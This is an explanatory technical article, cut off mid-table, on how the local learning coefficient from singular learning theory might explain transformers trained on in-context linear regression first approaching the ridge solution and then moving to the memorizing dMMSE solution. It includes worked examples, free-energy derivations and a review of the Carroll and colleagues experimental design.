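# Measuring the local learning coefficient while a transient solution forms and fades in transformers

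## In-context linear regression and the solution that appears and then fades

Researchers use in-context linear regression, a small, artificial training problem, to study how transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, learn from examples in their input. Each input is a list of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to work out the rule from the pairs and use it to make predictions. The problem is popular because the best possible predictions have exact formulas, so researchers can check which formula a trained network's predictions resemble.

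Some networks trained on in-context linear regression first learn a general method that works for any linear rule, then drop it for one that works only for the rules in their training data. In one explanation, from Bayesian learning theory, the general method is simpler, the later one is more accurate, and accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, which researchers can estimate from saved copies of a network. The main published test, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), compares networks at the end of training. Its curves over the course of training only partly support the explanation.

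### What the network has to do

A task is a vector w of D numbers. To build an input sequence, the experimenter picks a task and uses it to generate K pairs (xₖ, yₖ). Each xₖ is a vector of D numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is yₖ = w·xₖ + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The input does not include w. The network predicts each yₖ from xₖ and the earlier pairs, including their true labels, so its last prediction is based on K − 1 examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error, averaged over all K predictions. The original experiments, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), used D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25.

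Before training starts, the experimenter draws M tasks from a standard normal distribution and keeps them fixed throughout training. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks, picked at random. The number M is called the task diversity. The inputs and noise are new each time, so sequences almost never repeat, and the network can memorize only the list of tasks.

We can test a network on fresh sequences built from the M training tasks, or on sequences built from new tasks drawn from the normal distribution. The error on the new tasks is the out-of-distribution loss, and most of what follows is about how it changes during training.

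### Two predictors, two priors

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability given the pairs so far. Bayes' rule supplies the weights: the prior probability of a task times the likelihood of the observed pairs under that task. For normal noise the likelihood of a task w is proportional to

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

where the sum runs over the pairs already seen. A task that misses the labels by a lot gets a tiny weight. Everything else depends on the prior, that is, on which tasks one counts as possible to begin with.

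Suppose any task is possible, with a standard normal prior. Multiplying the likelihood by exp(−|w|²/2) gives another normal distribution, and its mean is the w that minimizes Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|². Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵ(ridge) = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their labels and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero. Neither M nor any training task appears in the formula.

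Now suppose that only the M training tasks are possible, each with prior probability 1/M. The average becomes a finite sum:

ŵ(dMMSE) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

Here each pᵢ is the likelihood of task wᵢ divided by the total likelihood of all M tasks. The name stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. A network can behave like this only if its parameters encode the M tasks in some form.

Both predictors give ŵ·x as the label for a new input x. They differ most when examples are scarce. Before the first example, ridge predicts zero, while dMMSE uses the unweighted average of the M tasks. After many examples from a training task, both estimates converge to that task. A network has reached the ridge or dMMSE solution when its predictions match the corresponding formula, regardless of how it computes them.

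### A case small enough to do by hand

In a simple case, D = 1, so each task is a single slope, and the two training tasks are +1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.125. The network receives one example, x = 1 and y = 0.4, and must predict the label for a second input, also x = 1.

Ridge gives 0.4 / (1 + 0.125) = 0.356. It takes the example nearly at face value and shrinks it a little.

dMMSE averages the two tasks, weighted by likelihood. Task +1 misses the example by 0.6, which gives it a weight of exp(−0.36/0.25) = 0.237. Task −1 misses by 1.4, which gives it a weight of exp(−1.96/0.25) = 0.0004. Task +1 is therefore about 600 times as probable, and the weighted average is 0.9983 − 0.0017, or 0.997.

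| Predictor | Prediction | Squared error if the task is +1 | Squared error if the task is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.356 | 0.415 | 0.002 |
| dMMSE | 0.997 | 0.00001 | 0.356 |

The errors are measured against the noiseless answer. If the sequence comes from the training distribution, a label of 0.4 almost certainly comes from task +1 with unusually large noise, so dMMSE correctly predicts 1 and ridge is far off. If the sequence comes from a new task with slope 0.4, the label is exactly right, but dMMSE treats its difference from 1 as noise. More examples from the new task don't correct this. After ten examples at x = 1 with labels that average 0.4, dMMSE's prediction is even closer to 1, while ridge's is close to 0.4.

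The example is hand-picked, but the ordering also holds when averaged over the noise in the one example. dMMSE has the lower squared error on the training tasks (0.007, against 0.11 for ridge), and ridge has the lower squared error on the new task (0.10, against about 0.43 for dMMSE).

With thousands of training tasks instead of two, some task would lie close to 0.4 and the two predictions would nearly agree. In general, the dMMSE formula approaches the ridge formula as M grows, so the extra training loss from using ridge instead of dMMSE shrinks, though it stays above zero for any finite M.

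### How transience came to light

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers at many values of M and asked which formula the finished networks resembled. Up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. At much larger M they matched ridge, even though dMMSE would have given them a lower training loss. For their main network, the task diversity threshold between these two outcomes lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below the threshold, more training data at the same M pushed the network toward dMMSE, while above it more data pushed the network toward ridge. The effect above the threshold is odd because a learner with the right prior over the M tasks would move toward dMMSE instead, which is why the paper's title includes the word "non-Bayesian".

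The networks above the threshold might have just needed more training to reach dMMSE, so the same team trained a smaller network for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. In these longer runs, below the threshold, the distance between the network's predictions and ridge's fell early in training, then rose again as the network approached dMMSE. The paper treats this pattern mainly as evidence about the threshold. The step at which the distance was smallest grew roughly as M to the power 0.47 for values of M up to 2¹⁰.

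Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, studied the same regression problem and focused on how the solution appears and then fades. They tracked the out-of-distribution loss during training. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks (128 to 2,048), the loss on new tasks fell until it matched ridge, then rose, and ended training between ridge and dMMSE. They called this "forgetting." Networks trained on 16 to 64 tasks generalized partly and showed no forgetting, and those trained on 8 or fewer did not generalize at all. They suggested, but did not test, that a bias toward simple solutions might cause the forgetting.

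Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported a parallel finding in classification in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters followed by one to classify, and the context always included examples of the right class. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the context or memorize which label goes with which character. To see which it was doing, they tested it on sequences with the labels reassigned at random, where only copying works. Accuracy on this test climbed well above chance and later decayed, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had missed the decay because it stopped at 500,000 steps; most of the new runs went to 50 million.

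Copying from context faded across network depths, dataset sizes and input types. It faded more slowly in wider networks, and L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, seemed to stop the fading entirely over the training times tested. This hints that the copying solution has smaller parameters than the solution that replaces it.

Carroll and colleagues later reproduced the regression result in their own training runs, for 16 to 128 tasks, and named it transient ridge. That range barely overlaps with the one Panwar and colleagues reported. The mismatch is less of a concern than it may seem, because the networks, noise levels and training schedules differ, and Raventós and colleagues had already shown that the threshold depends on network size and weight decay.

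Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, also saw this effect in a three-block transformer trained on noiseless regression with few tasks. In one feed-forward layer of the trained network, they then kept only the parameter directions that affect the output most. The edited network did worse on the training tasks but better on new ones, recovering about half of the performance on new tasks that it had lost since its best point in training. At least part of the general method therefore seems to remain alongside the memorized tasks, so "abandoning" the ridge solution may be too strong a word for what happens inside the network.

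### What an explanation has to answer

The training loss measures only the error on sequences from the M training tasks, and dMMSE is by construction the best predictor on those sequences. An explanation of transience therefore has to cover both why the network first reaches a solution that fits its training data worse than dMMSE does and why it later moves away from that solution.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a preference for accuracy would explain why networks move to dMMSE but not why they stop at ridge first, while a preference for simplicity would explain the stop but not why they leave. Singh and colleagues had already raised both questions for classification, where the departure is more puzzling because copying from context is enough to solve the training task. They guessed that attention, which a transformer uses to find a matching example, never matches quite perfectly,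 so memorized labels keep a slight advantage. In regression, the advantage of dMMSE is already clear, but the timing of the move still needs explaining, as does why networks above the threshold never leave ridge.

Two papers from 2026 answer both questions in simplified settings. The first, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), replaces the transformer with kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions. Kernel regression learns the low-degree polynomial parts of its target first and needs more data for the higher-degree parts. Here the target is dMMSE, and its parts up to degree three come close to ridge, so on this view ridge is a partly learned dMMSE.

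In the hand-worked case above, with both inputs fixed at 1, the dMMSE prediction is tanh(8y), an S-shaped function of the example's label y. The straight line that best fits this curve over the training data is y/1.125, which is exactly the ridge prediction. A learner that can so far fit only straight lines will therefore predict like ridge and appear to generalize.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to transformers. The kernel experiments stop at 50,000 training samples, and only theory extends the curves to 10¹². But Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on task sets with the higher-order statistics removed and the number of tasks unchanged, and those networks took much longer to memorize. This is decent evidence that the number of tasks, M, is a proxy for how far the set of training tasks departs from a normal distribution.

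*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies documents instead of regression. Each document draws its words at random from one of D fixed topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities over a vocabulary of K words. The general predictor counts how often each word has appeared so far and adds one to each count. Learning it requires estimating about K² numbers, regardless of the number of topics. The specialized predictor must learn the topics themselves, which takes D(K − 1) numbers, and its excess loss shrinks only as DK divided by twice the number of training words. With enough topics, a model can therefore learn the general predictor much earlier, and the specialized predictor overtakes it once there are more training words than topic probabilities to memorize. Transformers trained on such documents followed the predicted curves with no fitted constants.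 The theory also implies that specialization always wins with enough data, which is in tension with the regression networks that stayed at ridge through even the longest training runs tried.

Both papers explain the order of the two solutions by how much there is to learn in each, which the setup gives directly as a polynomial degree or a count of unknowns. A transformer's setup doesn't give this quantity directly. The number of parameters is the same for both solutions, so the trade-off between loss and complexity that Carroll and colleagues propose needs a measure of complexity that can differ between two settings of the same network's parameters.

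## What the local learning coefficient measures and what it predicts

The usual way to measure a model's complexity is to count its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models, includes a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n samples. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, point out that the formula relies on assumptions that generally don't hold for deep networks. One is that different parameter settings give different functions, which fails in a neural network because a great many settings give the same function.

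Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, built for models of this kind, replaces d/2 with a number that depends on the shape of the loss around the best parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of that number, the LLC, for the region around a single minimum. The LLC can therefore differ between the ridge and dMMSE solutions.

### Counting the settings that are almost as good

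Take a parameter setting w* that is a local minimum of the population loss L, which is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. Draw a ball around w* small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. Then pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the points in the ball with a loss below L(w*) + ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume follows

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

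The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c depends on the ball and the choice of coordinates. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when it equals 1, the logarithm disappears.

With m = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau and colleagues therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A solution with a low LLC works without much precision. If one solution's LLC is 20 higher than another's, each halving of the tolerance shrinks the first solution's low-loss region by an extra factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

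### Small cases

With one parameter, the volume is a length. For the loss w², the points with loss within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w at all, the length is the full width of the ball at every ε, and the LLC is 0.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. The sum can be below ε only if every term is, and it is below ε if each of the k terms is below ε/k. The volume under each condition is a product of one-parameter lengths, and both volumes scale with the same exponent. So a loss with d quadratic directions has an LLC of d/2, which is half the parameter count, as in the Bayesian information criterion. Making one of these directions quartic lowers the LLC by 1/4, and leaving one unused lowers it by 1/2.

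Products of parameters behave differently, and networks with more than one layer are full of them. Consider a network with two weights, f(x) = abx, and inputs whose mean square is 1. If the correct output is always 0, the squared error is a²b². It is zero along both axes, so the low-loss points form a cross. On the square from −1 to 1, the area of the cross is

4ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

which makes the LLC 1/2 and the multiplicity 2. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces multiplicity with the same loss. At ε = 0.0001 the cross covers 5.6% of the square. For the loss a² + b², the low-loss points form a small disc that covers less than 0.01%.

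The table lists some two-parameter cases, several of them from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its last column counts only the quadratic directions, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Multiplicity | Half the rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
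| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

A general method gives these numbers. By a theorem of Hironaka, we can change coordinates so that, near each point, the loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) … and the volume element gains a factor u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) …. Each coordinate that appears in the loss has a ratio (h + 1)/2k. The smallest ratio is the LLC, and the number of coordinates that share it is the multiplicity. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

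Finding the right coordinates is hard. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for every polynomial in two variables. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient. For a transformer with millions of parameters, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling.

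### Why the LLC is not curvature

The LLC measures how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as ε decreases, not how wide the region is at a given ε. Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of a low LLC as a wide, flat valley. For example, the loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w², and its low-loss interval is a tenth as wide. But both intervals shrink by the same factor when ε halves, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2, and the difference in curvature changes only c.

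Half the rank of the Hessian equals the LLC if every direction is either quadratic or completely unused. This fails for quartic directions because their second derivative at the minimum is zero, just like that of an unused direction. The last three losses in the table all have a Hessian of zeros, but their LLCs are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4.

Curvature can also change when the function doesn't. Suppose the two-weight network has to output x instead of 0. Its loss is then (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. At a = b = 1 the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 200, although the network computes the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues prove the general result that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change c but not λ, because it multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

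If a measure depended on how a network scales its layers, either the ridge or the dMMSE solution could score higher for reasons unrelated to what they compute.

### From volume to free energy

Bayesian learning doesn't produce one trained network. It produces a posterior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, which weights a prior φ(w) by how well each setting predicts the data:

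posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Here Lₙ(w) is the average negative log likelihood on n samples. Integrating the right-hand side over a region W gives the posterior mass of W, up to a factor shared by all regions. The local free energy Fₙ(W) is minus the logarithm of that integral, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass.

The LLC enters through the volume. Near a minimum w*, the factor exp(−n(L(w) − L(w*))) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where it is well above. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume of the points within 1/n of the minimum, which is V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

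Fₙ(W) = n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

Each doubling of the data halves the tolerance, and a solution with a high LLC loses more volume each time.

The argument above is only a sketch, because it ignores the randomness of the sample. Levine lists two conditions for the actual theorem. The log likelihood must be real-analytic, which roughly means that power series describe it exactly, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and nearby ones must be at most a constant times its mean. For the local version, Lau and colleagues also require that no equally good point in the ball has a lower LLC than w*.

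Earlier work that compared minima by free energy used a formula with (d/2) log n and the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. That logarithm has no finite value for neural networks, as Lau and colleagues note, because a single flat direction makes the determinant zero.

### When the posterior switches

Suppose one minimum behaves like ridge and another like dMMSE, each with its own region. Write ΔL for the loss gap, the amount by which ridge's loss exceeds dMMSE's, and Δλ for the LLC gap, the amount by which dMMSE's LLC exceeds ridge's. Subtracting the two free energies and dropping the lower-order terms gives

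log (mass of ridge region / mass of dMMSE region) ≈ Δλ log n − ΔL n

If both gaps are positive, the posterior prefers ridge as long as log(n)/n is greater than ΔL/Δλ. Beyond n = 3, log(n)/n decreases toward zero, so the posterior eventually prefers dMMSE, however small the loss gap is. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this mechanism internal model selection because it selects between regions of one model as statisticians select between models.

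With an LLC gap of 20 and a loss gap of 0.01, the two terms compare as follows:

| Samples n | LLC term, 20 log n | Loss term, 0.01 n | Log-odds for ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | +128 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | +84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 206 | 300 | −94 |

The crossover is abrupt and occurs near n = 19,800. The odds are about 80 to 1 in favor of ridge at 19,300 samples and about 100 to 1 against it at 20,300. Reducing the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the crossover to about 248,000 samples, and doubling the LLC gap to 40 while keeping the loss gap at 0.01 moves it to about 42,600.

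These sample sizes depend on the units of the loss. The formula requires a negative log likelihood, but the regression networks minimize squared error. For labels with normal noise of variance 0.125, the value Carroll and colleagues used for their data, the negative log likelihood is four times the squared error plus a constant. A squared-error gap of 0.01 therefore becomes a negative log likelihood gap of 0.04, and the crossover falls from 19,800 to about 4,200. The LLC stays the same, because multiplying the loss by a constant only rescales ε. Calculating a crossover from the loss and LLC gaps in a paper's plots therefore requires knowing the units, including whether one sample is a whole sequence or a single label.

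### A case with known coefficients

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough to derive the LLCs exactly. It has 18 parameters and is trained to compress six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and at the important solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves out one input and has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon represents all six inputs and has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The LLC gap of 1.5 agrees with the toy cases, because the hexagon fixes two more weights and one more bias, and each adds 1/2.

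The two leading terms predict a crossover at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term for the prior, which raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled from the actual posterior at many values of n, with ten datasets for each, and found that the hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

This is good evidence that the formula can work at a few hundred samples, even though the theorem describes only the limit of large n. The evidence comes from Bayesian sampling in a tiny network, and the authors put little weight on the comparison below about 400 samples. The result also shows that lower-order terms can matter, since a constant of less than 3 moved the crossover by about a third.

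### Three predictions for regression networks

Carroll and colleagues apply the log-odds formula to ridge and dMMSE at different task diversities. The loss gap shrinks as M grows, and they expect the LLC of dMMSE to rise, because the network has more tasks to encode. Together these give three regimes:

| Task diversity | dMMSE compared with ridge | Region the posterior prefers | Expected course of training |
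|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, much lower LLC | dMMSE throughout | Straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge at first, dMMSE later | Toward ridge, then to dMMSE |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge until n is very large | To ridge, with no departure before training ends |

The low regime makes sense if we consider M = 1. A network that has stored the only task can multiply each input by a fixed vector without using the earlier pairs, while a ridge network has to solve a regression problem inside every sequence. When M is large, there are many tasks to store. In these experiments a task has eight numbers, so storing one more adds roughly 4 to the LLC if it fixes eight quadratic directions. A real network might store tasks with a smaller increase per task.

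In the intermediate regime, both trends delay the switch, so the turning step should increase with M. The same trends lead into the high regime. The crossover is at about 248,000 samples with a loss gap of 0.001 and an LLC gap of 20, but at about 35 million with a loss gap of 0.0001 and an LLC gap of 200.

Researchers already knew most of this behavior before Carroll and colleagues proposed the explanation, so its match with the last column of the table is weak support for it. The predictions about the LLC are a stronger test. The LLC of dMMSE should start below that of ridge, rise with M, and exceed it around the task diversity where networks begin to pass through ridge. If dMMSE had the lower LLC at an M where transience is clear, the two leading terms could not explain why the network approached ridge.

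Lau and colleagues point out that the LLC depends on the data distribution as well as on the parameters. The training distribution changes with M, so ridge's LLC might change too, but Carroll and colleagues treat it as a single value.

### What the predictions take for granted

The derivation assumes that both regions surround local minima of the training distribution's loss. That is plausible for dMMSE if the network is large enough to represent it, because no predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks. The assumption is less obvious for ridge, which is exactly optimal only when the number of tasks is infinite. With finite M, there may be a path from ridge to dMMSE along which the loss always falls. Ridge would then be a slow part of the descent or a saddle, a flat point from which the loss falls in some directions. Levine notes that the LLC is undefined at a saddle because points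 with lower loss than the saddle always count as low-loss, so the volume doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does.

Even if a ridge minimum exists, the trained networks may not reveal it because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the parameters that shape early training may differ from those where a network finally settles. The variance condition is also harder to justify for ridge. Lau and colleagues note that it holds automatically when the model can match the data distribution exactly, but a ridge network can't do this when M is finite.

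Another premise is that the lower-order terms cancel. They didn't in the polygon network, and the regression transformers are far larger, with about 2.65 million parameters in the main experiments. A standard normal prior adds half the squared length of the parameter vector to the free energy. If the squared length were 1,000 greater for dMMSE than for ridge, dMMSE's free energy would be 500 higher, and the crossover at 19,800 in the first example would move to about 72,000. The 1,000 is invented, but a shift of this size is plausible for a network with millions of weights. A difference in parameter size could produce transience even if the LLCs were equal, and the effect of L2 regularization in Singh and colleagues' classification runs suggests there may be such a difference there.

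Finally, the explanation has to use training time in place of n, the number of samples the posterior is conditioned on in the Bayesian formula. A network in training sees new sequences at every step, so the number of sequences seen so far is a natural substitute, but the theory doesn't show that it is proportional to n. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some steps may count for more than others. The explanation therefore predicts an order of events and a direction of change with M, but not a particular turning step. It also assumes that gradient training follows something like the Bayesian trade-off, which Watanabe's theorem doesn't establish.

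The high regime depends most on this last premise. Taken literally, the formula implies that every network that can represent dMMSE well enough to beat ridge will eventually leave ridge. A network that stays at ridge is consistent with the theory only if it wasn't trained for long enough, if it can't represent dMMSE that well, or if training departs from the Bayesian pattern.

### Selection can also lower complexity

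The move from ridge to dMMSE trades a higher LLC for a lower loss, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that a drop in LLC at constant loss also lowers the free energy. By the free-energy formula, lowering the LLC by 5 at n = 20,000 reduces the free energy by about 50, as much as lowering the loss by 0.0025 would.

Between two regions with equal loss, the leading terms favor the one with the lower LLC at every n above 1, and its odds grow in proportion to n^Δλ. A switch from the complex region to the simple one therefore depends on the lower-order terms. For example, if the simple region's LLC is lower by 5 but the constants favor the complex region by 40, the preference changes when 5 log n = 40, at about 3,000 samples. Carroll and colleagues suggest that grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and finds a general rule much later, may be a switch of this kind.

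This limits what we can conclude from an LLC curve over training. Hoogland and colleagues saw LLC estimates fall during long stretches of training in their regression transformer, and say there is still no full theoretical account of those stretches. A network might simplify its internals while it moves from ridge to dMMSE, and the two effects on the LLC would then partly cancel. The explanation requires dMMSE to have a higher LLC than ridge, but the LLC doesn't have to rise at every step between them.

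## Choosing the training runs, the checkpoints and the solutions to compare

To check whether dMMSE has a higher LLC than ridge, we need networks close to each solution, and we need to know which checkpoints those are. Carroll and colleagues trained a series of networks that covers the whole range from dMMSE to ridge. Their design is worth copying, though I would shorten the learning-rate warm-up and add seeds.

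### The reference runs

The network is a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues had already studied how the same two-layer design, with about 52,000 parameters, develops when every sequence has a new Gaussian task (M = ∞), which makes ridge the best solution.

As in the original experiments, each task has 8 numbers and each sequence has 16 pairs, so the first eight predictions are made with too few examples to determine the task. Ridge and dMMSE differ most on these early predictions, so Carroll and colleagues consider it important to train and test on all 16 predictions instead of only the last.

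The series has 24 runs, 23 with a finite number of training tasks M, from 1 to 32,768, and one with M = ∞. Between 32 and 1,024, each value of M is about 1.4 times the one before, so the runs are concentrated where the behavior changes. The task sets are nested because the experimenters drew one long list of tasks and used the first M of them for each finite run. Going from 64 tasks to 128 therefore adds tasks without replacing any. The first task on the list, the root task, is in every finite training set, and sequences built from it are used to test all the networks.

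All 24 networks also start from the same random parameters, so differences between runs come from the training data. But because the main series has a single seed, we can't use it to estimate how much a turning step would move with another initialization or another list of tasks. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly, which slightly reduces this concern.

The optimizer is Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, without weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which could favor one of the two solutions, and we could not easily separate that effect from a bias toward a low LLC.

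Training lasts 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or 153.6 million sequences in total, compared with 128 million in the main runs of Raventós and colleagues. They tried batches of 128, 256 and 512 sequences, adjusting the number of steps to keep the total number of sequences fixed, and the finished networks behaved the same. Using larger batches to reduce the number of steps is therefore reasonable, although 1,024 is outside the range they tried.

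The learning rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then stays constant. The constant rate is useful for the high-M runs. If the rate decayed to zero, as it did for Raventós and colleagues, a network might stay at ridge only because its weights had stopped changing. By the end of training, all the networks had converged except those with M = 182 and M = 256, whose loss was still falling very slowly.

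Each run has 2,203 checkpoints. One set comes every 100 steps, and the other is spaced logarithmically, with each checkpoint about 1.2% later than the last. The logarithmic set is denser until roughly step 8,400, and the evenly spaced set is denser after that. Before step 2,570, where the M = 16 network turns, the logarithmic set supplies about 370 checkpoints and the evenly spaced set only 26.

### Locating the ridge phase

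The simplest signal is the out-of-distribution loss, which Carroll and colleagues measure on 512 fixed sequences with Gaussian tasks. They smooth the loss curve lightly and take the step where it is lowest as the turning step.

Every curve has a lowest point, so a turning step alone is not evidence of transience. For M = 1, the turning step is step 0, before any training. For M = 4,096 it is the last step, and for M = 1,024 it is step 145,300, which is probably noise in a nearly flat curve. To count as transient ridge, a run's loss has to come close to ridge's loss on the same sequences and then clearly rise.

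A second signal is the distance between the network's predictions and those of each ideal predictor. Raventós and colleagues define it as

Δ = average over sequences of (1/KD) Σₖ (network's kth prediction − ideal kth prediction)²

We can compute it for ridge or dMMSE, on training tasks or on new ones, but two of these four combinations add nothing to the losses. On new tasks, ridge's prediction is the expected label given the context. The error of that expectation is uncorrelated with anything the network could compute from the context, so the cross term in the squared error averages to zero:

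out-of-distribution loss = ridge's loss + D · Δ(network, ridge)

The network is therefore also closest to ridge on new tasks at the turning step, apart from sampling error. By the same argument, the distance to dMMSE on the training tasks is the excess training loss divided by D.

The distance to ridge on the *training* tasks is the more informative measurement. A network could do well on new tasks and still use what it has memorized on the training tasks. If it is close to ridge on the training tasks too, it is not using that information, even though dMMSE would predict better there. The distance needs a scale, because being near ridge means little at high M, where dMMSE is almost as near. Computing the distance separately for each position in the sequence also helps, because most of the variation with M in the finished networks was in the first five predictions, and averaging over all 16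 dilutes it.

### Joint trajectory principal component analysis

Both signals assume that we already know which two predictors to look for. Carroll and colleagues also used a method that doesn't, joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Here each point is one checkpoint, described by its predictions:

1. Take 512 sequences built from the root task and run every checkpoint of every network on them. Each checkpoint gives 512 × 16 = 8,192 predictions, which form one row of numbers.
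2. Stack the rows from all 24 runs into a single table, with about 53,000 rows.
3. Subtract each column's average, then find the direction in the 8,192-dimensional space along which the rows vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first.
4. Give each checkpoint two coordinates, its positions along these two directions, and join the checkpoints of each run in order. Every run becomes a curve in the same plane.
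5. Place the ridge predictor and each dMMSE predictor in the plane by the same projection.

Steps 1 to 4 don't use the ideal predictors, so the axes need not separate them. The second component nevertheless tracked the difference between ridge and dMMSE, and it depended most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions. The first component tracked the loss on the root task, which roughly measures training progress. At low M the curves went straight to dMMSE. As M increased, they bent further toward ridge before turning to dMMSE, and at high M they went to ridge and stayed there.

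The two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, so they miss most of the change in the predictions. The result also depends on which checkpoints are included, because PCA gives each one equal weight. Using only the evenly spaced checkpoints, most of which come from late in training, produced noticeably different curves. The number of test sequences mattered much less, and results were similar with 16 or more.

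### Turning points without a cause

A curve that bends toward a point and then away from it looks like strong evidence of transience, but PCA produces such curves from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, considered a walk of n steps in which every step is random and the number of dimensions is much larger than n. They proved that the walk's position along the kth component follows

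cos(πkt/n)

up to a constant factor, where t is the step. The first component is half a cosine wave and moves steadily from one end to the other. The second is a full wave, so it falls until the middle of the walk and then climbs back. Plotted against each other they form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The walk seems to approach something and turn around, although there is nothing there.

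A large share of variance in the first components doesn't rule this out either. For the random walk, the kth component holds a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, about 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed the parameters of an image classifier during training and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rightly treat their turning points as meaningful only because these coincide with the minima of the out-of-distribution loss. The contrast between runs is also harder to explain as an artifact than the shape of any one curve, since all the runs share the same axes and only some of them turn back from ridge. Still, the evidence for transience should come from the loss, with PCA as an illustration.

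### Where the runs went

Transience was clear from M = 16 to M = 128, where the out-of-distribution loss fell toward ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. At M = 6 and 8, the loss dipped only partially. At M = 182 and 256, it rose partway and finished between the levels of the two solutions, and from M = 362 upward it finished at ridge's level.

| Task diversity M | Turning step | Learning rate, share of maximum | Sequences seen per task | Final behavior |
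|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | 164,000 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | 6% | 102,000 | dMMSE |
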